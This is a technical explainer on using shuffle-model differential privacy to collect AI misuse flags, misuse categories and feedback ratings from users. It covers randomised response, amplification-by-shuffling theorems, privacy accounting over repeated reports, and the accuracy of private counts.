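# Collecting AI misuse reports and user feedback with shuffle-model differential privacy

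## Misuse reports, user feedback and the problem of trusting the developer

Shuffle-model differential privacy is a method for collecting statistics from many people while learning very little about any one of them. Each person's device adds random noise to a short message, an intermediary shuffles everyone's messages, and the organisation that wants the statistics receives only the shuffled batch. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the first formal analyses of this method.

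Companies that run AI systems want to know how often people use those systems for fraud or malware, and whether the answers are any good. The direct way to find out is to read the conversations, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and marriages. A company that only needs a count might be able to get it without reading the conversations.

Here, the "developer" is the company that runs the AI system and receives the data. Technical papers call it the analyst, the server or the data collector. A "report" is the short message that a user's device sends.

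### What a developer might want to collect

A developer could ask for any of five things, which run roughly from the least to the most revealing:

1. A yes/no misuse flag. A classifier (a program that sorts text into classes) on the device raises it when a request looks like, say, phishing, or the user raises it by pressing a button under a harmful answer. This takes one bit.
2. A misuse category, meaning one entry from a fixed list: fraud, malware, harassment and so on. A list of sixteen entries needs four bits.
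3. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is one bit again, but the developer will usually want to know which model version it refers to and what sort of task, and every label of that kind makes the report more distinctive.
4. A preference between two answers. If the developer is comparing an old model with a new one, "the new one was better" is enough. If it wants to train a model on the preference, it needs the prompt and both answers as well, and then the report is no longer short.
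5. The conversation itself.

Shuffling hides who sent a flag, category or bare rating because thousands of users send exactly the same one. A user's conversation is unique, so it stays just as recognisable after the shuffler removes the sender's name and changes its place in the queue. A count can show that phishing requests doubled after a release, but somebody has to read the text to find out what the new trick is.

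### Who can read conversations now

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It keeps them for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, and in exchange they become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this option for particular models. Retention became a matter of dispute in 2026.

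People read consumer chats too. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The ratings are used to improve the chatbot, for instance by making it less sycophantic, so this is more a case of collecting feedback than of looking for misuse. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows earlier uses of the chatbot and where in the world the person may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Anthropic and Google also have people review some chats.

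A thumbs-down is one bit of information, but according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing either thumb makes the company store the entire related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Attaching the text makes sense because a rating alone gives an engineer very little to fix, but users can't use the button to send only a rating. For chats that its safety classifiers flag as violations, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

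All these examples involve hosted chatbots, which run on servers that the developer controls. The developer has to process the text to answer it, so adding noise to a misuse flag on the user's phone adds no privacy. The developer can run the same classifier on its own copy of the conversation and get the flag without the noise. The text usually doesn't show whether the user liked the answer, so hiding ratings in a mixed batch would protect some information, though much less than the developer already has from the conversation.

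The method gives full protection only where the developer doesn't otherwise see the text. The clearest case is a model that runs on the user's own phone or laptop. Another is a model on a server with a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a part of the processor that is sealed so the developer's staff can't look inside, and outsiders can verify which program it runs. Reports from third parties also qualify, because a person who has received an AI-written scam message may never have used the AI system.

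Deploying companies, which build their own products on a developer's model, could also send reports. OpenAI's zero-retention customers, for example, have taken on the job of policing their users, and a company that would refuse to hand over its logs might agree to send a noisy count. OpenAI's servers still process the text, though, so part of the protection rests on OpenAI's promise not to store it.

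### Differential privacy

Removing names, the obvious first step, protects privacy only weakly. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, describes how comparing an "anonymised" dataset with public voter rolls identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts. Three film titles and the approximate dates someone watched them can also be enough to identify that person.

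Published totals can also reveal one person's data. Suppose a developer publishes the number of users at a firm whose requests triggered the malware flag, and also the same count excluding one employee. The difference between the two counts shows whether that employee was flagged. Dwork and Roth call this a differencing attack, and it works however large the two groups are.

Differential privacy rules out this kind of attack by limiting how much any one person's data can matter. Let M be a procedure that turns a set of reports into a published result, with some randomness in it. Let D and D′ be two sets of reports that differ in one person's report only. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

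Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose that if a user sends no report, there is a 10% chance that the published figures lead to something she would dislike, such as an audit of her employer. At ε = 0.1, sending her true report can raise this to at most about 11%. At ε = 1 the limit is about 27%, and at ε = 5 the factor e^ε is about 148, so there is practically no limit.

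The number δ (delta) allows for rare results where the ratio fails. It must be very small, because a procedure that picked one of n users at random and published her report in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it is clearly not private. For this reason, Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2025), in *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data*, repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. They regard ε up to about 1 as strong protection and ε of 5 or more as unsuitable for most applications.

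ε also limits what an attacker can learn about a person, even if the attacker knows everyone else's data. The privacy researcher and blogger Ted calculates this limit for δ = 0 in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*. At ε = 1.1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure of something about the target ends up between 25% and 75% sure. At ε = 5, an attacker who starts out 10% sure can end up 94% sure.

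The privacy guarantee weakens as a user sends more reports. If two results are each differentially private with parameter ε, together they satisfy the definition with 2ε, so a user whose device reports every day at ε = 0.1 could reach a total of ε = 3 after a month. Dwork and Roth state as a general law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". When a developer advertises a value of ε, it therefore matters a great deal whether that value covers one report or every report a person will ever send.

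Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the whole population, and isn't meant to. If the counts show a lot of phishing and the developer tightens its filters, the stricter filters affect every user, including those who never sent a report.

### Noise at the centre or noise on the device

The inequality does not specify who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted party collects the raw reports and adds noise only to the final result, so the result is very accurate. Publishing the number of misuse flags among 1,000 users at ε = 1.1 requires noise with a typical size of about 1, and the noise would be no larger for a million users.

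The central model of differential privacy requires a trusted party. For misuse reports, that would normally be the developer, whom some users don't want to trust. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US standards agency NIST, points out that the central model also gives no protection if somebody breaks into the server, since noise is added only to the server's output.

In the local model, each device adds noise to its own report before sending it. The simplest way to do this is randomised response, which Stanley Warner invented in the 1960s for surveys with embarrassing questions. The following version for misuse flags uses the numbers from Ted's example of a survey about illegal drugs. The device flips a coin. If it lands heads, the device sends the true flag. If it lands tails, the device flips a second coin and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The device therefore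 sends "yes" 75% of the time if its true flag is "yes" and 25% of the time if it is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which is about e^1.1, so this is differential privacy with ε ≈ 1.1.

Any single "yes" is now deniable. If 1% of users really trigger the flag, then a user who sends "yes" has about a 3% chance of being one of them. (This is good for the innocent, and it also means that a developer can't use such reports to find the guilty.)

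The developer can still estimate the total, because it knows how the coins work. Suppose 1,000 devices report and 400 of them send "yes". About 500 devices sent a random answer, and about 250 of those will have been "yes". Take these away and 150 are left, out of the roughly 500 devices that told the truth. That makes 30%, or 300 users out of the 1,000. In general, if each device sends a random bit with probability p and its true bit otherwise, Cheu (2022), in *Differential Privacy in the Shuffle Model*, gives the corrected estimate as

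(number of "yes" reports − np/2) / (1 − p),

which is right on average. With n = 1,000 and p = 1/2 it gives (400 − 250) / 0.5 = 300, as before.

The coins don't split exactly evenly, so the estimate in this example will typically be off by about 27 users, compared with about 1 in the central model. That error is tolerable when the rate is 30%, but misuse is usually much rarer. If 1,000 out of a million users trigger the flag, the typical error is about 870, nearly as large as the number the developer is trying to measure. Error in the local model grows with the square root of the number of users, and Cheu cites proofs that no local method can avoid this. NIST gives the real example of Apple's emoji statistics, which use the local model and are only useful for the most popular emoji.

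### The path of one report through the shuffler

In principle cryptography can remove the dilemma. With secure multiparty computation, a group of computers can jointly calculate a noisy total without any of them seeing the inputs. Cheu and colleagues judged in 2019 that this was still too costly in computing and communication for very large groups of users, and proposed shuffling as a much simpler operation that gets most of the benefit. Take a phone with an AI model running on it, and a developer who wants to know how often people ask that model for help with phishing. Putting together the setup that Murakami and colleagues describe with what is usual for a shuffler, one report travels as follows:

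1. A classifier on the phone checks the conversation and sets the flag to 1 or 0.
2. The phone applies randomised response, with a small p. Nearly always the true flag survives.
3. The phone encrypts the result with the developer's public key, so that only the developer can open it.
4. The phone sends the encrypted report to the shuffler. Whoever runs the shuffler can tell which address the report came from and when, and can't read it.
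5. The shuffler throws away the address, the time and any other identifying metadata. It waits until it has a large batch, puts the reports in random order and passes them on.
6. The developer decrypts the batch, counts the 1s and applies the correction for the known noise.

The shuffler can identify senders and the developer can read what they sent, but neither alone can match a sender to a message. Step 5 slows the method because a batch takes time to fill, so the method suits weekly statistics better than alarms.

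The phone can add so little noise because a shuffled batch of 1s and 0s contains no more information than its total. Cheu and colleagues observed that it is therefore enough to add noise to the total, which takes a fairly small number of random bits across the batch, however many users there are. Later theorems on "amplification by shuffling" quantify the privacy that shuffling adds.

With the same million users, if one device in a thousand sends a random bit, the typical error in the count drops from about 870 to about 22. A bound that Murakami and colleagues quote then gives ε of about 0.8 with δ at one in a hundred million, which is stronger protection than the coin-flipping scheme gave.

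This all depends on the shuffler hiding who sent each report. If it gives the developer a list of who sent what, each user is protected only by the noise her own device adds. That protection is measured by the local ε (written ε0), which is about 7.6 in this example. At that level, a single "yes" raises a 1% suspicion to about 95%. Making the local ε low enough to give useful protection on its own requires more noise on the device, which loses some of the accuracy.

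"Who do you trust with your sensitive data?" is how Canonne (2020), in *Trust Models, and Notions of Privacy*, sums up the choice between models. For reports to an AI developer, the answers look like this:

| Model | What users trust the developer to do | Whom else they must trust | What is left if the trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Guard the raw reports and publish only noisy results | Nobody | Nothing: the raw reports are out |
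| Local | Nothing | Nobody | The question doesn't arise |
| Shuffle | Nothing, provided that it can't get the shuffler's records | The shuffler, to mix the reports and keep quiet about who sent them; enough other users, to send properly noisy reports | The local ε |

The bottom row includes other users because each user's report is hidden among theirs. If most of the batch comes from accounts that the developer controls, the developer can subtract those accounts' reports and look at the few that remain.

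The table also assumes that the software on the device can be trusted. In the local and shuffle models, a program on the device randomizes the data, and for an AI product the developer will usually write that program. Outsiders can at least inspect a program that runs on their own phones, which they can't do with one that runs on a server.

Cheu and colleagues suggest running the shuffler as a mixnet, a chain of servers under different operators in which each server removes one layer of encryption and reshuffles the batch. The shuffle stays secret as long as one server in the chain is honest. Much of the theory assumes that such a shuffler exists. In *How to Securely Shuffle?*, Damie, Hahn and colleagues (2025) criticize papers on the subject for often treating the shuffler as a black box and overlooking the practical weaknesses of existing shufflers.

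## Proofs that shuffling strengthens privacy

Shuffling alone does not give differential privacy. Suppose the phones add no noise, and the developer already knows the true flag of every user but one. In a differencing attack, it can subtract the flags it knows from the total to get the last one. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model*, point out that shuffling hides nothing from an attacker who knows this much. Differential privacy has to hold even then, so each phone must add some noise. The theorems on amplification by shuffling establish how much privacy a small amount of noise gives once the reports are shuffled. They share the idea that a phone adding noise usually sends an answer that depends on the user's data, but occasionally sends a random one that doesn't. These random answers are what hide one person's true answer, since the attacker may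 know other people's truthful answers and can subtract them.

### The first theorems

Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, proved the first theorem that covers local noise in general. They built on an older result about sampling: if an analysis uses a random tenth of the users, each user's (small) ε falls to about a tenth, since she probably wasn't in the sample. After a shuffle the developer doesn't know which position in the batch is hers, and this uncertainty turns out to work much like sampling. For ε0 below 1/2 and at least 1,000 users, the theorem simplifies to

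ε = 12 · ε0 · √(ln(1/δ) / n).

With a million users, ε0 = 0.4 and δ = 10^-8 (the δ used in every example below), this gives ε of about 0.02. But a phone with ε0 = 0.4 sends the wrong yes/no flag 40% of the time, so the counts are inaccurate again, as in the local model. The theorem is useless with weaker noise, since at ε0 = 4 its general form gives an ε above 100,000 for a million users.

Cheu and colleagues, working at about the same time, found the correct growth rate for randomised response on yes/no data, the only case they considered. Their ε grows in proportion to e^(ε0/2)/√n, whereas the bound of Erlingsson and colleagues grows like e^(3ε0)/√n. At ε0 = 4, e^(ε0/2) is about 7 and e^(3ε0) is about 160,000. Much of the later work tried to extend the smaller exponent to every kind of noise.

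### The privacy blanket

Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model*, gave a proof that is easy to follow for reports with a fixed list of possible answers. Take the list of sixteen misuse categories. Each phone sends a random category with a small probability γ (gamma), and otherwise the true one. The argument then runs like this:

1. About γn phones send a random category and the rest tell the truth. The shuffled batch contains no more information than a tally: so many reports of fraud, so many of malware, and so on.
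2. Give the attacker more than any real attacker would have, namely every other user's true category and a list of the phones that answered at random. A guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones.
3. The attacker takes everybody else's truthful reports out of the tally. This leaves a heap of random answers plus one report from the user under attack.
4. If her phone happened to answer at random too, her report reveals nothing about her. So suppose that it told the truth.
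5. The attacker wants to know whether her category is fraud or malware. Let n1 be the number of fraud reports left in the heap and n2 the number of malware reports. The probability of seeing this heap if she is a "fraud" user, divided by its probability if she is a "malware" user, is exactly n1/n2.
6. Both numbers are close to γn/16, apart from chance variation and her single report. If they are large, their ratio is nearly always close to 1, and the attacker has learned almost nothing.

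In step 6, ε sets the limit on the ratio, which should stay below e^ε, and δ is the probability that an unlucky batch breaks that limit. Balle and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1, an average of 14 ln(2/δ)/ε² random answers per category is enough, or 27/ε if that is larger. For ε = 1, this is about 270 per category, or 4,300 for all sixteen.

The required number of random answers doesn't depend on how many users there are, so a larger batch needs less noise per person. In a batch of a million, fewer than one phone in 200 has to answer at random, and in a batch of ten million, fewer than one in 2,000.

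Balle and colleagues call the heap of random answers the "privacy blanket", and they show that every kind of local noise has one. For each message a phone might send, take the smallest probability that any possible input gives it. Adding up these minimum probabilities gives γ, the part of the phone's behaviour that doesn't depend on the data. For randomised response with k possible answers,

γ = k / (e^ε0 + k − 1).

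For any other local noise, γ is at least e^−ε0, because local differential privacy allows the probability of a message to vary between inputs by a factor of at most e^ε0. At ε0 = 4, this guaranteed minimum is 1.8%. The blanket makes up 3.6% of yes/no reports under randomised response, and 13.5% of reports if the phone adds Laplace noise (random numbers that are usually small and occasionally large) to a rating between 0 and 1.

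Balle and colleagues derived a closed-form bound for arbitrary noise, which grows like e^ε0/√n. Its e^ε0 factor greatly improves on e^(3ε0), but the bound is still worse than the one Cheu and colleagues proved for yes/no flags.

### Clones

*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) closed that gap with a simpler argument. The blanket consists of answers that are possible for every input. But the attacker is only trying to tell two inputs apart, such as fraud and malware, so other people's reports only need to look like reports of fraud or malware some of the time.

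Whatever a phone's true data, it sends each message with at least e^−ε0 times the probability it would have if the data were "fraud", and the same is true for "malware". We can therefore describe each of the other n − 1 phones as behaving exactly like a fraud user's phone with probability (e^−ε0)/2, exactly like a malware user's phone with probability (e^−ε0)/2, and in some third way otherwise. The phone's program doesn't actually choose among these behaviors, but the split describes the probabilities correctly, which is all the proof needs. Feldman and colleagues call the first two kinds of report "clones".

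Even if the attacker knows which reports are clones and everything about the others, they have only two counts to work from: how many reports look like fraud and how many look like malware. Each clone is equally likely to fall in either count, and the targeted user adds one to either the fraud or the malware count. With a million users and ε0 = 4, there are about 18,300 clones, so each count is about 9,150. The attacker has to detect one extra report in a count that chance typically moves up or down by about 68.

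This also explains the exponent. The variation is about half the square root of n·e^−ε0, so one person's influence relative to it is proportional to e^(ε0/2)/√n. Cheu and colleagues had found the same growth for yes/no flags, and the clone argument extends it to any noise with a finite ε0. The argument also holds when the choice of noise depends on earlier reports, which matters when a company trains a model step by step on users' data.

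### The formula and its correction

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, then found more clones. If they copied only the parts in which the "fraud" and "malware" behaviours differ, a phone's chance of producing a clone rose from e^−ε0 to 2/(e^ε0 + 1), which is nearly double for large ε0. For yes/no flags this is exactly the probability that the phone sends a random bit. The resulting bound is

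ε = ln( 1 + (e^ε0 − 1) · ( 4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε0 + 1)·n) + 4/n ) ),

and it is valid for ε0 up to ln( n/(8 ln(2/δ)) − 1 ). With δ = 10^-8 and yes/no flags, it gives these values:

| Users in the batch | Local ε0 | Random answers in the batch | ε after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4 | about 36,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | about 670 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 4 | about 360 | 1.04 |

At ε0 = 8 a phone sends the wrong flag about once in 3,000 reports. This is almost no noise, yet the user still gets an ε below 1 as long as the shuffler works correctly. A company with ten thousand users gets a weaker guarantee than this even at ε0 = 4, where phones send the wrong flag about 54 times as often. Lowering δ from 10^-8 to 10^-12 raises the ε in the top row only from 0.17 to 0.20.

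Users who share their noisy reports with the developer don't count towards n, as Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026) explain in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*.

Feldman and colleagues originally stated the bound for all local noise, but their published proof contained a mistake, and they later added an erratum. In the general case, some reports are neither fraud-like nor malware-like. The proof assumed that, once the number of such reports is known, the target's report is equally likely to be among them whichever category she has. In fact, this chance also depends on how the other reports split between fraud-like and malware-like. The bound still holds where the noise never puts the target's report into this third group. This is true of randomised response with any number of answers, and of RAPPOR, which turns the answer into a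 string of bits and randomises each bit separately. For other local noise, Feldman and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds but have not proved it.

So a developer who collects flags, categories or thumbs by randomised response can use the formula unchanged. A developer who adds Laplace noise to a numerical rating should fall back on the 2020 bound, which gives 0.23 and 1.09 instead of 0.17 and 0.87. That bound doesn't apply to ten thousand users at ε0 = 4.

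Murakami and colleagues, whose 2025 version of the bound gave the ε of 0.8 in the earlier example, omit this correction and state the bound for any local noise. They also print the final 4/n outside the bracket that (e^ε0 − 1) multiplies, which changes the values in the table by less than 0.01. Applying the formula to noise outside the proven class is more serious, because the developer would be promising users a guarantee that nobody has proved.

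### Why the gain stops for very weak noise

For a million users, the formula applies only when ε0 is at most about 8.8. Above that, a developer who relies on the formula can promise users only the local ε0.

The limit on ε0 ensures that each batch is likely to contain enough random answers. At the highest permitted ε0, the expected number in a yes/no batch is 16 ln(2/δ), or about 306, for any number of users. With fewer, the random answers in some batch are too likely to fall in a way that exposes somebody. In an extreme case where only 18 phones are expected to answer at random, the probability that none of them does is about 1.5 in 100 million, which is more than δ. In a batch with no random answers, the well-informed attacker can subtract everybody else's report exactly.

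With between 18 and 306 random answers, shuffling still strengthens privacy somewhat, but only an exact calculation shows it. Feldman and colleagues (2020) give numerical evidence that amplification disappears once n·e^−ε0 falls to the order of ln(1/δ), so the ceiling isn't merely a weakness of the proof.

The share of random answers shrinks in proportion to e^−ε0. For their number to stay fixed, e^ε0 can grow only as fast as the number of users, n, so ε0 can grow only as fast as ln n. Ten times as many users raise the ceiling on ε0 by ln 10, or about 2.3. The ceiling is 4.2 for ten thousand users, 6.5 for a hundred thousand, 8.8 for a million and 11.1 for ten million.

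This is not a major obstacle for short reports, because at ε0 = 8 a yes/no flag is already almost always correct. But it means that even a very large number of users won't protect every kind of data that has had only a little noise added. If a developer collected passages of text with a local ε0 of 30, the formula would require more than 10^15 users to give any amplification.

### One report or one user

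The privacy values in the table apply to one report in one batch. If each phone reports every day at ε = 0.17, a user's ε reaches about 5 after thirty days by simple addition, a level that Murakami and colleagues consider unsuitable for most applications. The thirty δs add up to 3 × 10^-7.

Simple addition is very pessimistic here, because it assumes that every day turns out as badly for the user as the guarantee allows. With a million users and ε0 = 4, the noise moves each day's count by about 133. A user whose flag is 1 on all thirty days raises the month's total by about 29 compared with a user whose flag is always 0, while the noise in that total is about 730. Her effect on the total grows in proportion to the number of days, and the noise grows with the square root of that number, so after thirty days she is only about five and a half times as visible as after one.

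Rényi differential privacy is a version of the definition that uses this. It measures a weighted average of how much a result reveals, whereas ordinary differential privacy limits the worst case. One can add these averages over many reports, then convert the total into an ε and a δ. Feldman and colleagues proved the correct rate of growth for shuffled reports (the erratum changes only the constants), and they recommend this method when people report repeatedly.

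A rough calculation for the example, which treats the daily counts as normally distributed, gives an ε of about 0.2 for the whole month. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for a single day, so the formula's 0.17 was about five times too high. A developer can't publish these estimates as guarantees, but they suggest that thirty daily yes/no reports are much safer than an ε of 5 would imply. The estimates assume that the shuffler works every day. Without it, the local ε0 of 4 adds up to 120 over the month by simple addition, and the user's phone has sent her true flag on all but about one of the thirty days.

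The guarantee also weakens when a user sends several reports in the same batch, because the definition compares sets of reports that differ in only one report. If a user triggers the misuse flag ten times in a day and her phone sends a report each time, the batch contains ten of her reports. The ε for all ten together can be as high as 1.7, and her δ grows more than tenfold. The users who trigger the flag most often therefore get the least protection, and they may well have the most to hide.

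The remedy is for the phone to send one report per period, whatever happened in it. Each week, for example, the phone could report whether any request triggered the flag, so that one report covers the user's whole week. Erlingsson and colleagues note that their theorem carries over directly when each noisy report comes from a whole batch of records. The developer now learns how many users triggered the flag but no longer learns how many requests did, so it can't distinguish someone who tried once from someone who tried five hundred times.

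If a user sends one such report a week at ε = 0.17, their total ε over a year is 8.7 by simple addition, or about 0.25 by the rough calculation. Any thumbs ratings and misuse categories sent from the same phone also count towards the user's total.

### Exact accounting and other kinds of noise

A developer who relies on a formula that gives an ε five times too high will make the phones add more noise than necessary. Recent work has mostly turned to computing ε directly.

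Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*, put the clone and blanket arguments into a common framework and found that the older one, the blanket, is better. When computed numerically, it gives the tightest general bound now known. Balle and colleagues' 2019 formula was loose because they used a simple inequality to get an explicit expression. Su and colleagues also proved lower bounds of the same form, so one can check how much room for improvement is left. Their program handles only noise with a finite ε0, and its running time can grow with the square of the number of users.

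Takagi and Liew (2026) remove both in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*. They argue that ε0 is a poor guide to how well noise works with a shuffler. The clearest example is Gaussian noise, the usual choice for numerical data in the central model. In the tails of its bell curve, the ratio between an output's probabilities under two different inputs grows without limit. Gaussian noise therefore has no finite ε0, and the formulas above give no guarantee for it, even though such extreme values almost never occur. Kinds of noise with the same finite ε0 can also differ in how much they gain from shuffling. Randomised response, for example, gains more when there are more possible answers.

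In its place Takagi and Liew propose the "shuffle index" χ (chi), a single number that one can calculate from the probabilities of the local noise. For large batches,

ε ≈ (1/χ) · √(ln n / n), with δ of the order of 1/n,

so the noise with the largest χ is the best choice for a shuffler. For randomised response with three or more answers, their upper and lower bounds agree in the limit, which means that no further cleverness could improve the result. For Gaussian and Laplace noise a narrow gap remains. They also supply a program for batches of a given size. It keeps the relative error within a limit that the user chooses, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to n. In their experiments on estimating a distribution, noise from the Gaussian family offered a better balance of privacy and accuracy than noise with a finite ε0. A developer collecting numerical scores would thus have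 reason to consider it, which the earlier theorems didn't allow.

Mutual information measures how much the shuffled batch reveals about one user's input on average. Su and colleagues show that even an attacker who knows everyone else's data learns at most about (e^ε0 − 1)/(2n) nats (one nat is roughly 1.44 bits). With a million users and ε0 = 4, that is about 0.00004 bits, compared with the one bit in a yes/no flag. This is reassuring for the typical user, but it can't replace ε and δ because an average could hide a rare batch that exposes someone completely.

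Shvets (2026), in *Fixed-Composition Shuffle Asymptotics in the Full-Support Gaussian Regime*, calculates the actual size of this leak for large batches of reports on a yes/no fact. In the example above, his formula gives about a quarter of the upper limit if the attacker starts out undecided between the two flags. The estimate of 0.03 for one day's ε follows from the same theory.

Shvets also warns against treating users' flags as independent when the number of triggered flags is fixed. If exactly 1,000 of a million users have triggered the flag, assuming that each did so independently with a probability of one in a thousand makes the leak look smaller than it is. The assumption adds randomness that isn't there, since the attacker in the definition knows everyone else's flag. In an example where phones can send three different messages, it makes Shvets's measure of the leak 20 to 31% too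 small. Since ε scales with the square root of that measure, it would come out about 11 to 17% too low.

Shvets revised the paper in July 2026 and withdrew some broader claims from an earlier version, including claims about finite batches. His limits apply as n grows while the share of flagged users stays away from 0% and 100%. They are less dependable near those extremes, where misuse rates usually lie. This matters less for yes/no randomised response, because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the true rate. To get a figure that a developer can promise its users, Shvets recommends an exact calculation for the actual mechanism and batch size, or a bound with an explicit error term.

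## Proofs about accuracy: counting misuse reports

Shuffling is supposed to make counts nearly as accurate as in the central model, and one example is enough to test this. A million phones each send a yes/no misuse flag, and 1,000 of the true flags are "yes". Each phone uses a local ε of 8, for which the amplification formula gives an ε of about 0.87 after shuffling, with δ = 10^-8.

### A million users and 1,000 true flags

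In randomised response, a phone sends the wrong flag with probability q = 1/(e^ε0 + 1). If k of the n true flags are "yes", the developer should expect nq + k(1 − 2q) reports of "yes". It therefore subtracts nq from the number it receives and divides by 1 − 2q. Each report has variance q(1 − q), whatever the true flag is. The phones draw their noise independently, so the variances add up to nq(1 − q). Dividing by 1 − 2q and putting in the value of q gives

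standard error = √(nq(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q) = √(n·e^ε0) / (e^ε0 − 1).

The error does not depend on k, the number of true flags. It is as large for 1,000 flagged users as for 500,000, so rare misuse is harder to count with a small relative error.

In the local model, ε0 itself has to be 0.87. A phone then sends the wrong flag almost 30% of the time, and the standard error is about 1,100 people, which is more than the number the developer wants to measure. Nearly one estimate in five would be below zero. Every phone adds the same variance, so the error grows with √n, while the number of true flags grows with n. The relative error therefore shrinks as the user base grows, but at this misuse rate the developer would need about 3.7 billion users to get the relative accuracy that shuffling gives with a million.

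With shuffling and ε0 = 8, about 335 phones send the wrong flag, nearly all of them a false "yes". The developer receives about 1,335 reports of "yes" and subtracts 335. The number of false reports varies by about √335, so the error is about 18 people, or 1.8% of the true count. In a batch of ten million, each phone can send the wrong flag a tenth as often for the same ε, so the error stays at 18. In the local model it would rise to about 3,500.

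In the central model, the developer counts the true flags and adds Laplace noise once, to the total. One user can change the total by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. This is about 1.6 people, regardless of the number of users.

Shuffling therefore removes the √n factor, but the error is still about eleven times that of the central model. Part of the difference is due to δ. In Cheu's survey, the error of shuffled randomised response is of order √(log(1/δ))/ε, compared with 1/ε in the central model. Lowering δ to 10^-12 at the same ε raises the error from 18 to about 22, whereas Laplace noise gives its guarantee with δ = 0.

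An error of 18 hardly matters for tracking a weekly misuse rate. If people misuse the system independently of one another, the true number varies by about 32 from week to week by chance alone. Errors by the classifier on the phone matter much more. If it wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, it adds 999 false flags to the 1,000 true ones, and correcting for the privacy noise doesn't remove them.

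### Why everyone has to report

Phones with nothing to flag have to take part because their false reports hide the true "yes" reports. If phones sent a message only after seeing misuse, the shuffler could use the senders' addresses to identify people who had seen it. The developer would also receive exactly 1,000 messages, and this count, having no noise, would be open to a differencing attack.

Adding noise to the content of the messages doesn't solve this. Suppose the 1,000 phones report whether the misuse was fraud or malware, still with ε0 = 8. The crowd has shrunk from a million people to 1,000, and on average fewer than one of them answers at random, so shuffling adds practically nothing to the protection the local ε already gives.

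Every phone therefore has to send one report per period, on a schedule that doesn't depend on whether any misuse occurred. A phone with no misuse to report sends a noisy "no", even if its owner never opened the AI system during that period. A button for reporting a harmful answer should only set the flag for the next scheduled report, because an immediate message would show the shuffler who pressed it.

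This rule makes it harder to collect reports from people who receive AI-written scams. A web form for victims would break the rule, so the developer would need an app that also sends a "no" every week from people who haven't received a scam.

Some phones will be switched off or offline. Cheu calls a protocol robust if its guarantee still holds when only half of the users follow it. In the example, losing half of the phones raises ε from 0.87 to about 1.09. If 90% of them are missing, a local ε of 8 is above the formula's limit, so the formula guarantees no amplification. The developer should therefore choose the noise for the smallest batch it expects, and the shuffler should hold back any smaller batch.

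This kind of robustness protects only privacy. If people who misuse the system are more likely to turn reporting off, the count will be too low, no matter how many other users take part.

### The best possible count from one message

Better mathematics can close some of the gap between 18 and 1.6, but not all of it if each phone sends only one message. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* that if δ shrinks like a power of 1/n, the squared error of any single-message protocol must grow at least in proportion to log n, whereas in the central model it stays constant. A developer that insists on δ = 0 gains nothing from shuffling single messages because, as Cheu explains, the noise on each phone must provide the full ε guarantee by itself, as in the local model.

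In a large batch, the error can't fall below about 4.3 people, even if the developer settles for a much weaker ε, because of the risk that a batch contains no noise. The same risk limits amplification. If the phones send λ wrong flags on average, the probability that they send none is about e^−λ, which has to be below δ. For δ = 10^-8, λ must be at least 18.4, and the error is about √λ, or 4.3 people.

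*Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) derives the exact limit for very large batches. Solving its equation for ε = 0.87 and δ = 10^-8 gives about 60 wrong flags in the whole batch, compared with the 335 that the amplification formula requires. The error falls from 18 people to about 8. The result isn't yet a guarantee for a million users, because the error term in the paper's approximation is far larger than 10^-8 at that size. A developer would have to run an exact calculation for its own batch. The smaller noise also raises the local ε from 8 to about 9.7, so users lose more privacy if the shuffler fails.

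Shvets also determined when randomised response is the best single-message method. If a message can take only two values, no other noise does better in the limit. If messages can take more values, the answer depends on which mix of true "yes" and "no" flags is hardest to protect, because randomised response must add enough noise for every mix. It is optimal exactly when no mix needs more noise than the one in which everybody else's flag is "no". Otherwise, phones can do slightly better by occasionally sending an additional value.

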